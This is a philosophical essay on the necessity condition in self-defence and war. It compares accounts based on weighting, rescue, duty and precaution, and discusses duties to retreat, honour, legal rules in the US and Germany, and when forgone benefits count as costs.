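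They add that some philosophers think people owe more help to those who are physically near them. If necessity were a duty of rescue, an attacker's distance would presumably affect how much unnecessary harm a defender may do to him, which seems absurd.

### What the attacker must bear himself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, in a single clause, an account that grounds necessity in the attacker's duty to bear burdens. It cites Quong's article *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2023), a reply to three critics of his book. The catalogue record for that article lists a right of rescue among its subjects, so the intended citation may have been David Clark's *The Demands of Necessity* (2023), which is also in the entry's bibliography.

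The encyclopedia does explain the wider idea about liability behind such an account. On this view, a person is liable to a harm if he has a duty to bear it, however the duty arose. Victor Tadros, a philosopher of criminal law, gives the example of taxes, which people are liable to pay because they have a duty to, even though they haven't forfeited any right by misbehaving.

In self-defence, a defender may impose on an attacker the harm he would have a duty to take on himself to protect her. To find how much she must sacrifice for a less harmful option, we ask whether he would have a duty to suffer the extra harm to spare her the extra cost. A murderer should certainly suffer a broken leg rather than let his victim break her arm, so she may push him off the ledge. He probably doesn't have to die to save her from a bruise, so she has to accept the bruise.

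An obvious objection is that this only restates the problem, since anyone unsure whether a victim may kill a murderer to avoid a broken arm will be just as unsure whether the murderer has a duty to die to spare her one. The best reply is that other cases supply evidence about such duties. McMahan's bruised bystander suggests that even an innocent person may have to take a bruise to save a murderer's life, so it would be odd if the murderer had to die to prevent one. Most people would also say that someone may not put an innocent person at a 10 per cent risk of death to save his own life. If so, even a person who had done nothing wrong would have to die rather than impose that risk, and a murderer can hardly owe less. A broken arm falls between these two harms, and neither case shows whether a murderer must die to prevent it.

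Philosophers also disagree about how far wrongdoing increases what a person must bear. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Jimmy is drowning, and Sally won't pull him out because she would get her shoes wet. He can save himself only by knocking her into the water, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers, and climbing out over her. Sally had no duty at first to give up a finger for him. Several philosophers think that by refusing the easy rescue she has made herself liable to lose one, while Adil Haque thinks she is liable only to the cost she should have borne to rescue him. Haque's limit protects people who fail to help much more than it protects murderers, since a person must refrain from murder even at very great cost to himself.

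### Precautions for the sake of innocent people

Steinhoff thinks it is a mistake to base the requirement on the attacker's rights. He argues that a culpable attacker, who shows no respect for the limits on violence, loses his own right against proportionate defence, even when that defence is unnecessary. On his view, the defender is still unjustified in using the large grenade, but for reasons unrelated to the attacker's rights.

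Bill did not know that Jill was about to commit murder, so his shot at her was unjustified in the same way, even though she was liable to it. For Steinhoff, a defender who uses more force than she needs likewise takes too little care to avoid harming someone she has no right to harm. The necessity requirement is a precaution meant to reduce the chance that defenders will needlessly hurt innocent people, and it has to be fair both to those people and to the defender, who is innocent too.

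The limit this implies is low, and Steinhoff calls his criterion "very harsh on aggressors". He does not give a formula, but a rough one shows how low the limit could be. Suppose that harm to a culpable attacker counts for nothing and harm to an innocent person counts in full. A defender who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the man she is about to kill is innocent would then have to accept an expected harm up to 5 per cent as bad as death to avoid killing him. She would have to accept a bruise but could refuse a broken arm. If she were 99.9 per cent sure of his guilt, she could refuse the bruise as well.

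That last result is the main problem. Imagine a defender who knows for certain that her attacker is a murderer and that nobody else is near. There is no innocent person to protect, but it still seems wrong for her to kill him when she could stop him just as safely by breaking his arm. Steinhoff could reply that real defenders never have such certainty and that a sensible precaution applies even when it turns out to be pointless. This defends the rule, but what seems wrong in the imaginary case is surely that a man dies for nothing, and the reply doesn't capture that.

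### Whether unnecessary force wrongs the attacker

Steinhoff's view belongs to a wider dispute over whether unnecessary harm wrongs an attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gunman who chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, unaware that the victim has a parachute and could safely jump. Internalists, including McMahan, hold that a person can be liable only to necessary harm, so a victim who shoots instead of jumping wrongs the gunman. But then the gunman seems entitled to defend himself. McMahan replies that the gunman bears more responsibility for the fact that somebody must suffer, but Helen Frowe and Jonathan Parry point out in the entry that the victim's own choice makes the harm unavoidable. Externalists hold that the gunman's liability depends on what he has done and not on the victim's other options. The victim acts wrongly by shooting but does not wrong the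 gunman, who may not shoot back. Externalists then struggle to explain why pointlessly hurting an attacker seems to wrong him. Quong's partial forfeiture is a compromise in which the attacker loses one right and keeps another. The dispute is mostly about who may complain or resist when a defender refuses a required sacrifice, and less about how large the sacrifice is. Even McMahan allows that an attacker might be liable to a harm that is unnecessary only because another option offered a better trade-off. A victim who kills a murderer to avoid a fairly minor injury could then be acting wrongly without wronging him.

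### Attackers who are blamelessly mistaken

Externalism is hardest to believe when the attacker has made an honest mistake. In one of McMahan's cases, a homeowner sees on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, who doesn't know about the escape, rings her doorbell to ask for a phone after his car breaks down nearby. She mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. If the twin could save himself by stepping aside but kills her instead, he seems to wrong her. Frowe and Parry suggest that she or her family might be entitled to compensation.

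On the discounting account, her innocence raises w. Suppose the twin can shoot first and be certain to survive, or shout an explanation that has a 0.7 chance of stopping her. Shouting adds 30 to his expected harm and spares her a harm of 100. If w were 0.2, as for a murderer in earlier examples, he would have to accept at most 20 in added expected harm, so he could shoot. If her innocence raises w to 0.5, the limit is 50, so he has to shout.

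That is a lot to ask of a man who has only rung a doorbell. McMahan and Michael Otsuka think the homeowner is liable because she knowingly risked someone's life, and that if she turns out to be wrong, it is fairer for her to suffer the harm than for him to. But this explains less if she believes the man at the door has come to murder her child, because on her evidence she must then shoot. Philosophers who think people may give their own lives extra weight would also let the twin refuse some sacrifices that an impartial comparison would demand.

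In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (2014), which *The Demands of Necessity* cites, Saba Bazargan argues that someone like the homeowner is liable only to the harm she risks causing multiplied by her degree of responsibility. Any harm beyond that needs a lesser-evil justification. If she threatens a harm of 100 and is one-tenth responsible, she is liable to 10. If the twin killed her, he would have to justify the remaining 90 as the lesser evil, which he could not do if his alternative were a broken arm.

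Quong doubts that the amount of force a defender may use varies gradually with the attacker's blame. He compares two muggers who are about to commit the same assault, one with no excuse and one under mild pressure from other people, and finds it implausible that their victims may use different amounts of force. He thinks the importance of the threatened right sets the limit. His examples concern proportionality and partial excuses, though, so a reader could agree with him about the muggers and still think that a reasonable mistake that fully excuses the attacker makes a large difference.

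The limit rises on the other accounts too. Steinhoff holds that innocent attackers forfeit only their right against necessary defence, so unnecessary force wrongs them, and his precautions are meant partly to protect them. On the duty account, the homeowner presumably has to bear less for the twin than a murderer would. The rescue account is harder to apply. Fabre observes that Quong does not explicitly discuss mistaken attackers, and she suggests that his account works differently for them. If guilt lowers what an attacker is owed, as she argues, the full standard of rescue applies to innocent attackers. But if Quong is right that guilt never lowers it, the twin owes the homeowner no more than he would owe his murderous brother.

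### What each account demands

The table applies the four accounts to a defender who could kill a culpable attacker without harm or risk to herself, or could accept the harm or risk shown and stop him without hurting him. On the earlier scale, the broken arm and the 10 per cent risk of death are equally bad for her. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the accounts.

| Account | A bruise | A broken arm | A 10 per cent risk of death |
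|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Must accept | No definite verdict without w; must accept if w is above 0.1 | No definite verdict without w; must accept if w is above 0.1 |
| Rescue | Must accept | No definite verdict; depends on whether the cost is modest | Probably need not accept |
| Attacker's duty to bear costs | Probably must accept | No definite verdict | Probably need not accept |
| Precaution | No definite verdict; depends on the danger to innocent people | Probably need not accept | Probably need not accept |

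## Retreat, lost freedom and other costs of avoiding a fight

Philosophers usually count bruises, broken arms and risks of death as the defender's costs. But she can avoid a fight in many ways that leave her unhurt, such as walking out of a bar, handing over her wallet, or keeping away from a man who has threatened her. If only bodily harm counted, C, the cost to her of the milder option, would be zero in all these cases, and she would have to give way whenever it was safe to do so. Anyone willing to threaten violence could then decide where she went and what she kept.

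### Leaving a party and staying away from one

Quong tests this with two cases, which Fabre restates. In Two Options, Albert has started a life-threatening attack on Betty at a party, and she can either kill him or go home. In Dangerous Party, Betty is still at home when someone reliable tells her that Albert will assault her if she goes to the party. She can stay home, or go and survive the attack by killing him. Quong holds that Betty must leave in Two Options and that she wrongs Albert if she kills him instead. In Dangerous Party, he thinks she may go, and may kill Albert once he attacks.

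Betty seems to lose an evening out either way. If necessity is a duty to rescue Albert when that takes only a modest sacrifice, as Quong believes, she should apparently have to stay at home too. He rejects that because it would imply that a woman who killed an abusive partner in self-defence wronged him if she could have taken steps to avoid making him angry. It would also imply that a Black American who refused yet another abusive police stop, and then killed the officer who threatened his life, wronged the officer. Quong calls such conclusions outrageous, and Fabre agrees. But Quong can't avoid them just by claiming that the precautions are too burdensome, because he admits that some, such as thinking about which neighbourhoods to drive through, aren't especially so.

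He relies instead on what he calls the interpersonal test, which he takes from an example by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. A kidnapper tells a child's parents that he will kill the child unless they pay. Perhaps they ought to pay, since the child will die if they don't. But the kidnapper can't demand payment on that ground, because he is the one making it true and he can't justify doing so. Albert is in the same position before the party. He might tell Betty that she owes it to him to stay at home, since otherwise she will have to kill him, but that is true only because he will choose to attack her.

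But Albert seems to fail this test in Two Options as well, since Betty has to choose between leaving and killing him only because he is attacking her. Quong's answer depends on timing. Suppose Betty decides at six o'clock. In Dangerous Party, Albert has not yet threatened her at six, so he is not liable to any force and has none to claim rescue from. In Two Options, he has already made himself liable by six, and he can ask Betty to use the least force that a modest sacrifice allows.

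Fabre replies that an attacker's liability at one time does not settle what he can ask of his victim later. In her case Domestic abuse*, Albert dislikes the picnic that Betty has packed for their date. He punches her, shouts that he will kill her and puts a knife to her throat. She can kill him, or she can knee him in the groin, run to the car and flee home. On Quong's view, Albert could tell Betty that she owes it to him to flee. But he chose to draw the knife after throwing the punch, and he can still put it down. Many attacks proceed in stages like this, and the attacker forces the choice at each one. Quong's distinction would then cover only attacks that the attacker can no longer stop, for instance because he has already fired the gun or released the poison.

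Fabre concludes that Quong must treat the two parties alike. She thinks Betty does not wrong Albert by killing him in either case, but she leaves open whether the killing would be justified overall. She acknowledges that her view conflicts with every account of necessity she can think of.

Her reply succeeds against Quong's argument from timing. But if the interpersonal test applies at every stage of an attack, it leaves the attacker with too little protection. The man whose victim has two grenades could also stop attacking at any moment, so he would have no complaint if she used the large one when the small one was just as safe. Steinhoff could accept that result, but Quong's account is meant to rule it out. An attacker's continuing choice to attack therefore isn't enough to cancel his claim. If Betty may refuse to stay at home, part of the reason must be what staying at home does to her.

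### Keeping a milder option available

Betty goes to the party and so gives up a harmless option before the attack begins. A defender can do the same by leaving a non-lethal weapon behind. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Villain tries to kill Victim, who has both a Taser and a gun. Victim destroys the Taser and can now survive only by shooting Villain dead. Destroying the Taser hardly seems to make the killing necessary. In a variant, Victim knows Villain will very probably attack him today and deliberately leaves the Taser at home. The encyclopedia suggests that if the first killing violates necessity, the second plausibly does too, although this is less clear the more Victim would have had to give up to keep the milder option.

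Daniel Schwartz defends this approach in *Necessity Historically Considered* (2020). He argues that the defender must select the least harmful means as soon as there is "a solid presumption" that the attack will happen, which may be well before it does. A defender who fails to acquire or keep that means can end up in breach of necessity with no way to correct it. Even then, Schwartz thinks Victim may have a lesser-evil justification for shooting Villain rather than letting Villain kill him. The shooting would be excessive harm, which achieves something valuable but does more damage than it had to, whereas the murder would be wanton harm, which achieves nothing valuable.

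According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonas Haeg rejected that distinction in 2025. He sees no more reason for a third party to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. He also thinks that Victim may kill several murderous attackers after destroying his Taser, although several deaths are not a lesser evil than one. Haeg instead proposes one standard for culpable attackers, under which only the options the defender has at the time matter, and another for attackers who are not culpable. Under the second, the defender's earlier choices also matter, and having thrown away a milder option makes his defence harder to justify, though not always impermissible.

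Haeg's proposal fits the party cases well. It lets Betty go to the party where a culpable Albert will attack her, and it helps explain a variant in which Fabre thinks she should stay away. In that variant, Betty's identical twin Carla has viciously attacked Albert several times and has threatened to kill him the next time she sees him. Albert doesn't know that Betty exists. Betty knows that he will mistake her for Carla and attack, and she has no time to warn him. Fabre is firm that Betty wrongs Albert if she goes anyway and then kills him. Betty would lose the same evening by staying home, but she would give it up to protect a man who has made an honest mistake.

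The proposal is less convincing about the destroyed Taser. Victim would have given up nothing by keeping it, and he destroyed it when he could have used it to end the attack. How much the defender must give up seems to matter more here than the timing or the attacker's guilt. If Betty takes a Taser to the party, she still has her evening out, but if she stays at home, Albert has taken that evening from her. So she could be required to bring the Taser but not to stay at home.

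States have less excuse than individuals for losing milder options. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes a principle of precaution that underlies both necessity and proportionality when police use force. The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the suspects were about to set off a bomb, but it still found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. Planning an operation so that nobody has to shoot is part of the authorities' job, and it does not take away the kind of freedom that Betty would lose.

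### How small losses become large

Small sacrifices can add up to more than a defender is required to give up. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a party is a harm of 0.1 to Betty, that death is a harm of 100 and that w, the weight on Albert's harm, is 0.2. The required sacrifice for sparing Albert's life is then 20, so she should miss one party to spare it. But if Albert will be at a party every week and nobody will stop him, staying at home for four years is a harm of 208 × 0.1, or 20.8, which exceeds the limit. Since Albert can die only once, she has to compare his death with the whole series of missed parties, not with each one separately. If the police will arrest him tomorrow, she has only one evening to count.

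This depends on whether many small losses can add up to something comparable to a death, which some philosophers deny. But four years of exclusion from ordinary social life seems different from 208 unrelated annoyances. *The Ethics of Continuing Harm* makes the related point that the harm of kidnapping, slavery and domestic abuse depends on how long it lasts as well as how bad it is at any moment. A victim may be entitled to use more force to escape years of confinement than to escape an hour of it.

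Precautions also have to be discounted by the chance that they will make any difference. Betty knows that Albert will attack, but most people who change their route or their clothes to avoid violence face a small risk on any given day. If p is the chance that going out will end in a killing, the required sacrifice is

p × w × H

where H is the harm that the precaution would spare the attacker. With the same numbers and a chance of one in 10,000, that comes to 0.002. A detour that costs 0.1 is already fifty times too expensive. So Quong may not need Cohen's kidnapper to explain why people can refuse everyday precautions against unlikely attacks. He needs more help with a partner whose violence is nearly certain, but there the precautions may fill every day of the victim's life.

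Addition still can't explain everything. Suppose a different man threatens Betty each week, and killing one of them wouldn't deter the next. Each week she can save a man's life by missing one party. The formula compares 0.1 with 20 every time, so she never goes out again. If that is unacceptable, she must lose more by staying in than the pleasure of the party. People with no authority over her are deciding how she lives, and the more reliably she obeys, the more they can get by threatening her.

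### Honour and humiliation

The philosopher Daniel Statman offers a different explanation of what a victim loses by yielding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts one of his cases, in which gunmen surround a man named Wayne and are virtually certain to kill him. Wayne has enough bullets to shoot one or two first. Since that won't save his life, the necessity requirement seems to forbid it, and Statman thinks a theory with this implication refutes itself. He argues that the gunmen threaten both Wayne's life and his honour, meaning his standing as a person whom others may not simply use or destroy. Wayne can defend his honour by resisting even if he can't save his life.

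Joseph Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability* (2016), asks whether the same reasoning permits a victim to stand her ground. She can kill a culpable attacker, or leave without risk or burden and call the police, who will subdue him without harming him. Either option protects her body, but if leaving doesn't protect her honour, the two are not equally effective. Bowen distinguishes the loss of honour from the distress of being humiliated, which is a psychological harm and so belongs in C alongside her injuries. Honour is supposed to be something she can lose even if she feels no distress.

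Helen Frowe, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, accepts that victims may harm an attacker to defend their honour, but only up to a point. Being treated as someone who may be killed is bad, but less bad than being killed. She thinks honour can justify a moderate injury such as a broken wrist, but not death, blindness or paralysis. So the victim at the cliff edge, who could escape by parachute, might be allowed to break the gunman's leg but may not shoot him dead. If a broken leg is a harm of 12 and w is 0.2, honour is then worth at least 2.4 to the victim but less than 20.

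The University of Reading's *Retreating from Necessity*, the abstract of a talk, points out that the dispute over whether the gunman may shoot back also bears on retreat. Frowe, an externalist, thinks he has only a limited right to fight a victim who refuses to jump. In her view, a bystander could permissibly break both the victim's legs to stop him killing the gunman, but probably could not permissibly kill or paralyse him.

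Bowen doubts that honour can play even the limited role Frowe gives it. If the attacker violates the victim's honour only when he harms her, she can protect it by leaving. If he violates it as soon as he attacks, breaking his leg comes too late to defend her honour and can only restore it. It is then unclear why she could not break his leg the next day, which Frowe doubts is permissible. Bowen also asks why a victim has to express her equal standing by injuring someone. Gandhi's followers expressed theirs without violence when British soldiers brutalised them during the Salt March. Statman answers that violence is the conventional way to protect one's honour, and Bowen replies that we should then reject the convention.

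These objections are weaker against an appeal to liberty than against an appeal to honour. If a man orders Betty out of a public square and she obeys, she loses the use of the square, and she can explain that loss without a theory of what his order expresses. Liberty is therefore a better candidate than honour for what a defender loses by retreating, but this doesn't tell us how much lost liberty would outweigh a man's life.

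### What the law makes people give up

The older English formula leaves open whether a defender must retreat. The *McCann* judgment quotes a Royal Commission of 1879, which described the common law as allowing a man to use force to defend his "person, liberty and property" if the harm he was preventing "could not be prevented by less violent means". A person who walks away prevents the injury but not the loss of liberty, so a court still has to decide how much the liberty matters.

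The Model Penal Code is more definite. Section 3.04 forbids deadly force if the defender knows that he can avoid using it "with complete safety by retreating", by handing over a thing to someone "asserting a claim of right thereto", or by complying with a demand that he refrain from something he has no duty to do. The property clause covers a dispute over who owns a bicycle, for instance, but not an ordinary robber's demand for a wallet. A defender need not retreat from his "dwelling or place of work" unless he started the fight or his attacker works there too. The exception for a shared workplace does not extend to a shared home, so a woman whose partner attacks her in the home they share does not have to leave it.

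The Code therefore requires a large sacrifice of liberty in public places but no sacrifice of safety. With w at 0.2, weighing would require the defender to accept up to a 20 per cent risk of death to spare a murderer's life, if he lost nothing else by running away. The Code does not require him to accept any risk that he knows about. It also lets him use non-deadly force without retreating first, which does fit the weighing approach. If leaving a bar is a loss of 3 and a punch would do the attacker a harm of 4, the defender must sacrifice at most 0.8 to spare him, so he may stay and throw the punch. If he would have to kill the attacker, the limit rises to 20 and he must leave.

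Stand-your-ground laws remove the duty to retreat in public. The best-known one, which Florida passed in 2005, gives a person attacked in any place "where he or she has a right to be" the right "to stand his or her ground". The statute still requires a reasonable belief that deadly force is "necessary" to prevent death or great bodily harm, so Frowe slightly overstates when she writes in The Philosophers' Magazine that these laws abandon the necessity condition. But she is right where retreat is concerned, because someone who could avoid the threat by crossing the road has no legal duty to cross it.

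According to *Cracking Self-Defense's Intractable Difficult Cases*, some supporters justify these laws almost entirely by the defender's autonomy, which they would protect "at any price". Frowe's main objection is that defenders make mistakes. Honour gives a victim a reason to stand her ground only against a culpable attacker, but these laws also protect people who reasonably but wrongly believe they are in danger. George Zimmerman killed Trayvon Martin in Florida in 2012, and Frowe argues that Martin posed no threat and had lost none of his rights. She denies that anyone's right to be in a public place whenever they like could outweigh an innocent person's right not to be killed.

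A small chance that an attacker is innocent can change whether a defender must retreat. Suppose that by leaving she would lose 25 in liberty and honour combined. If she is certain that he is a murderer, she is required to sacrifice only 20, so she may stay and kill him. If there is a 10 per cent chance that he is innocent, and harm to an innocent person counts in full, the average weight on his harm rises from 0.2 to 0.28. The required sacrifice is then 28, so she has to leave. Supporters of the laws can answer that a frightened person has no time to work out whether she can escape safely. But the Model Penal Code already allows for this, because it requires her to retreat only if she knows that she can do so safely.

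German law has long favoured the defender. Section 32 of the German Criminal Code permits, in translation, the defence that is "necessary to avert a present unlawful attack". The defender must use the mildest of the equally effective means, but he does not normally have to flee or rely on a less certain method. An old German legal adage holds that right need not yield to wrong, and Weimar-era courts took this far enough to let an owner shoot at an apple thief if he had no other way to stop him. *Self-Defense and Imminence* borrows the German distinction between force against an imminent attacker and force against someone who is threatening but not yet attacking. The second kind is called a "justifying defensive emergency" and has to meet different criteria.

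The table compares these rules for a defender who would otherwise have to kill a murderous attacker.

| Rule | Safe exit from a street | Exit with a 5 per cent risk of death | Safe exit from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Must leave | Need not leave | Need not leave |
| Florida | Need not leave | Need not leave | Need not leave |
| Germany | Normally need not leave | Need not leave | Normally need not leave |
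| Weighing, with w = 0.2 | Must leave if the lost liberty is below 20 | Must leave if the lost liberty is below 15 | Must leave if the loss of the home is below 20 |

German courts no longer let owners shoot people to stop them from stealing apples, and they also limit self-defence depending on who is attacking. A defender generally has to retreat from a small child or a person suffering from delusions if she can do so safely, but not from a thief. She would give up equally little by retreating from any of them, but only the thief would be using her retreat to get something he has no right to.

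## When a forgone benefit counts as a cost

When Betty stays at home to avoid Albert, nobody injures her, but she misses a party she would have enjoyed. This loss is a forgone benefit, a gain she would have had under the riskier option but not the safer one. Forgone benefits can be much larger than this, and they can belong to people other than the defender. If they count in full, someone whose dangerous act would also do a lot of good may inflict much more harm than someone whose act would only keep him safe. But a defender who gave them no weight would have to ignore losses that seem plainly relevant, such as the death of a person she was about to save.

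### A rescue that the attack prevents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with a case called Interrupted Rescue. Valerie is about to save Billy's life when Amanda wrongfully attacks her. The attack will break Valerie's finger, which will prevent her from saving him. She can stop Amanda only by seriously harming her. If only the finger were at stake, Valerie would not be permitted to do very much to her. It seems plausible that she may do more because Billy will otherwise die, but the entry leaves open how much more, and whether she may kill Amanda.

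The answer depends on how heavily the lost rescue counts. Let the benefit weight (v) be the number that multiplies a forgone benefit when we compare it with a harm of the same size, and let B be the size of the benefit. The test for a harsher option then becomes

w × H ≤ C + v × B

where w × H is, as before, the weighted harm that the milder option spares the attacker, and C is what that option costs in injury, risk and lost freedom. On the earlier scale, a death is a harm of 100 and a broken finger a harm of 3. If w is 0.2, killing Amanda does a weighted harm of 20. Letting her break the finger costs Valerie 3 and Billy 100 × v, so Valerie may kill her if v is at least 0.17. But Amanda only means to break a finger, so her w is presumably higher than a murderer's. If it is 0.5, v has to be at least 0.47.

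One reason to set v below 1 is that Amanda does not kill Billy. She only keeps Valerie from stopping what is killing him. Many philosophers think that causing a harm is harder to justify than preventing someone else from stopping it. If they are right, Amanda wrongs Billy less than a murderer would and may be liable to less defensive harm. But according to the encyclopedia, someone who maliciously blocks a person's escape from a fire is plausibly liable to defensive harm, even though he did not start the fire. If Amanda attacks Valerie so that Billy will die, she seems no better than the man who blocks the escape.

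What Amanda knows also matters. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a terrorist has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan thinks the man is not liable to be killed, because he has no reason to suspect that his call will endanger anyone. If Amanda were equally ignorant about Billy, she would be to blame for the broken finger but not responsible for his death.

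Kaila Draper discusses a similar case in a 2016 book on the ethics of war. Fotion quotes Draper's general principle of liability in *War and Individual Rights*, a review of the book. Under this principle, a person is liable to necessary and proportionate harm if she threatens to infringe someone's rights, thereby endangering the interests those rights protect, and is more responsible for the threat than the victim is. Amanda is clearly liable for the finger under this principle. Whether she is liable for Billy's death depends on what rights he has. If rescuing him is dangerous enough, he may have no right that Valerie do it, but he arguably still has a right that nobody stop her when she is willing to. If he does, his death is one of the harms that Amanda threatens, and there is little reason to discount it.

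Valerie can appeal to Billy's life even if Amanda is not liable for it. *Proportionate Defense* (McMahan, 2014) describes a combined justification, in which an attacker is liable to part of the harm she suffers and the rest is justified as the lesser evil. Suppose Amanda is liable to a harm of 10 for attacking the finger. If McMahan's rough ratio of five to one applies to smaller harms too, saving Billy would justify another 20. Valerie could then do Amanda a total harm of 30, which is as bad as three broken arms, but could not kill her.

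### Opportunities that the defence uses up

Amanda's attack prevents Billy from being rescued. A defence can also prevent people from being rescued, because it uses time and money that could have done good elsewhere. McMahan argues that such losses are irrelevant to both proportionality and necessity.

McMahan's argument starts from the comparison with doing nothing. A person who submits to an attack does nothing, but a state that stays out of a war spends its money on something else, and it is unclear which alternative to compare with the war. Gregory Kavka proposed whatever the state would most probably have done. But if the state would otherwise have committed a genocide that killed more people than the war, the war would count as proportionate however destructive it was. Hurka proposed the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. McMahan replies that this might be collecting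 debts from poor countries. If the state fought instead, those countries' relief at keeping their money would help to offset the deaths of bystanders in the war, which seems arbitrary. He concludes that only the good and bad effects of the defence itself count.

McMahan thinks the other losses still matter morally. Suppose a state can afford either a humanitarian war that would stop the wrongful killing of 10,000 people or a programme against a fatal disease that would save 100,000. He thinks the war might satisfy both conditions and still be wrong, because it would rule out the much more important disease programme. That might be so even if the state had no duty to do either. He suggests just war theory needs a further principle for such cases, though he would not write it into law.

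In *War and poverty*, Oberman (2017) counts some of these losses when judging proportionality. In his example, a state's harvest has just failed when a neighbour seizes a worthless strip of its territory. With its old equipment, the army could win the strip back in a long war, but a thousand of the state's citizens would die, too many for the war to be proportionate. With new equipment it could win quickly and lose hardly anyone, but buying the equipment would use up the money for importing food, and a million people would starve. If a thousand deaths are too many to accept for the strip, so are a million, and it would be absurd to call the short war proportionate just because the army would not cause the famine.

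Oberman counts a forgone benefit as a cost only if the state had a duty to provide it. A rich state that fights for its territory could instead have bought everyone in the world a television, but the missing televisions don't add to the costs of the war because it had no duty to buy them. The first state did have a duty to feed its people. On his view, the hungry are already entitled to the money for food, and a government that spends it on the army takes it from them. So v is 1 for the food and 0 for the televisions.

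A duty can also depend on what someone is willing to give up. Oberman imagines a man escaping from a burning building who finds a baby and a caged parrot. Carrying either would put his life at risk, so he may leave both. But if he carries out the parrot, he acts wrongly, because he was willing to take the risk that excused him from saving the baby. Similarly, a state might have no duty to fund either a humanitarian war or a programme against disease, but if it is going to fund one of them, it might have a duty to choose the programme.

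McMahan and Oberman could therefore condemn the same war on different grounds. The difference matters more when the state has no duty, conditional or otherwise, to provide the lost benefit, because Oberman then has no reason to include that benefit in the calculation, however large it is.

### Which good effects can justify a harm

A war may also bring benefits that nobody was fighting for. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka argues that some of them can't help to justify it, even though they are real goods. For example, bored soldiers may enjoy the fighting, and artists may produce more profound work because of it. He applies this even to a large economic benefit. The Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, and another war might end another recession, but he denies that a boost to GDP could make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate.

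The goods that do count are, first, those in the war's just cause, such as stopping an invasion or a genocide. Hurka adds some goals, such as deterrence, that could not justify starting a war on their own but can strengthen the case once there is another just cause. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 gave Britain a just cause, but so few people lived there that defending them may not have been worth a war. Hurka thinks deterring other aggressors may have done more to make the war proportionate.

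Economic goods are harder to classify. Suppose that Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and driven up the price of oil. Hurka thinks most people would count preventing that economic damage in favour of fighting him. He suggests that economic goods may count when they result from achieving the just cause, but not when they result from the means of pursuing it. Lower oil prices would follow from driving Saddam out of the oilfields, which is the just cause, while a wartime boom comes from building tanks, which is only a means.

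Few such restrictions apply to harms. If a war damages the world economy or prevents the creation of great art, Hurka counts that fully against it, even though an economic boom or a flowering of art would not count in its favour. The criterion also affects necessity, because it limits which alternatives a government has to consider. Hurka argues that spending the cost of the Gulf War on aid to Africa was not a relevant alternative for the United States, even though it might have done more good, because aid would not have freed Kuwait or achieved anything else that counted in favour of the war.

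The most serious objection to this criterion comes from McMahan's 2016 chapter on war. Suppose one military operation costs some civilians on the enemy side part of their income, and another brings the same civilians an equal gain, for instance by building a road through their valley. Because the gain comes from the means of fighting, Hurka's criterion would count the loss and ignore the gain, although the civilians end up no poorer. McMahan thinks the gain can offset the loss. An equal benefit may be enough if the same people lose and gain, but the benefit has to be substantially greater than the harm if it goes to different people.

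This seems right about the civilians, but it does not make the bored soldiers' pleasure a reason to kill anyone. McMahan disagrees with Hurka about harm to bystanders, but agrees with him about the people an army attacks. Enemy soldiers may be liable to attack as a means of stopping their invasion, but not as a means of stimulating the economy.

The same distinction applies to a private defender. Suppose a newspaper would pay Betty a fortune for her story if she killed Albert and nothing if she disarmed him. The lost fee cannot help to justify killing him, even if it is worth far more to her than the party. She would have gone to the party if Albert had left her alone, but she could earn the fee only by killing him. An attacker has to answer for the benefits he takes away, but not for the profit someone could make from his death. Billy's rescue is like the party in this respect, because he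 would have lived if Amanda had not attacked.

Draper's principle for going to war does not distinguish between types of benefit, at least in the wording Fotion quotes. If a war inflicts more unjust harm than some alternative, its overall advantage must far outweigh the extra unjust harm. Economic gains could count toward that advantage, but they would have to be very large. This protects bystanders by giving extra weight to harm done to them, whereas Hurka does so by not counting some benefits.

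McMahan also describes a war that might be justified without a just cause in his sense. People in one country are starving, and a neighbouring country could feed them, but only by imposing so much hardship on its own people that it is permitted to refuse. McMahan thinks the starving country might still be justified in seizing the food. Its neighbour has done nothing wrong, so the only justification is that the food would keep people from starving. It would be much harder to defend a war that made comfortable people richer, even if enough of them gained to make the total benefit as large.

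### Preventing harm and conferring benefits

The moral and legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin explains this difference in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), which is mainly about whether parents may impose the burdens of life on a child who cannot agree to be born. She argues that harming someone without consent is easier to justify when it saves him from a greater harm than when it gives him a "pure benefit", a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm.

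A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to pull him out of danger. But a surgeon may not break an unconscious patient's arm to give her an exceptional memory or twenty extra IQ points, even if the benefit to her would outweigh the injury. Shiffrin's best-known example involves a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortably off, and he has no way to visit or contact them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may decide he is better off overall. Shiffrin thinks he still has a legitimate complaint, which he would not have against a rescuer who broke his arm to save his life.

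Shiffrin's argument relies on her view that pain, disability, disease and death are harms in themselves, roughly because they impose on people a condition that conflicts with their will. A comfortable islander who never receives any gold is not in such a condition, so missing the gold does not harm him. This differs from a common view, on which an event harms a person if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

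A cure for cancer easily passes Shiffrin's test, because someone with cancer is already in a harmful state and a drug that removes it prevents further harm. Delaying the drug is therefore unlike failing to drop gold on the rich, and v for a cure should be 1. But this does not make it permissible to impose every risk that brings a cure closer. In Shiffrin's examples, the person who suffers the harm also receives the good. If the risk falls on people who do not have cancer, imposing it has to meet the stricter lesser-evil standard.

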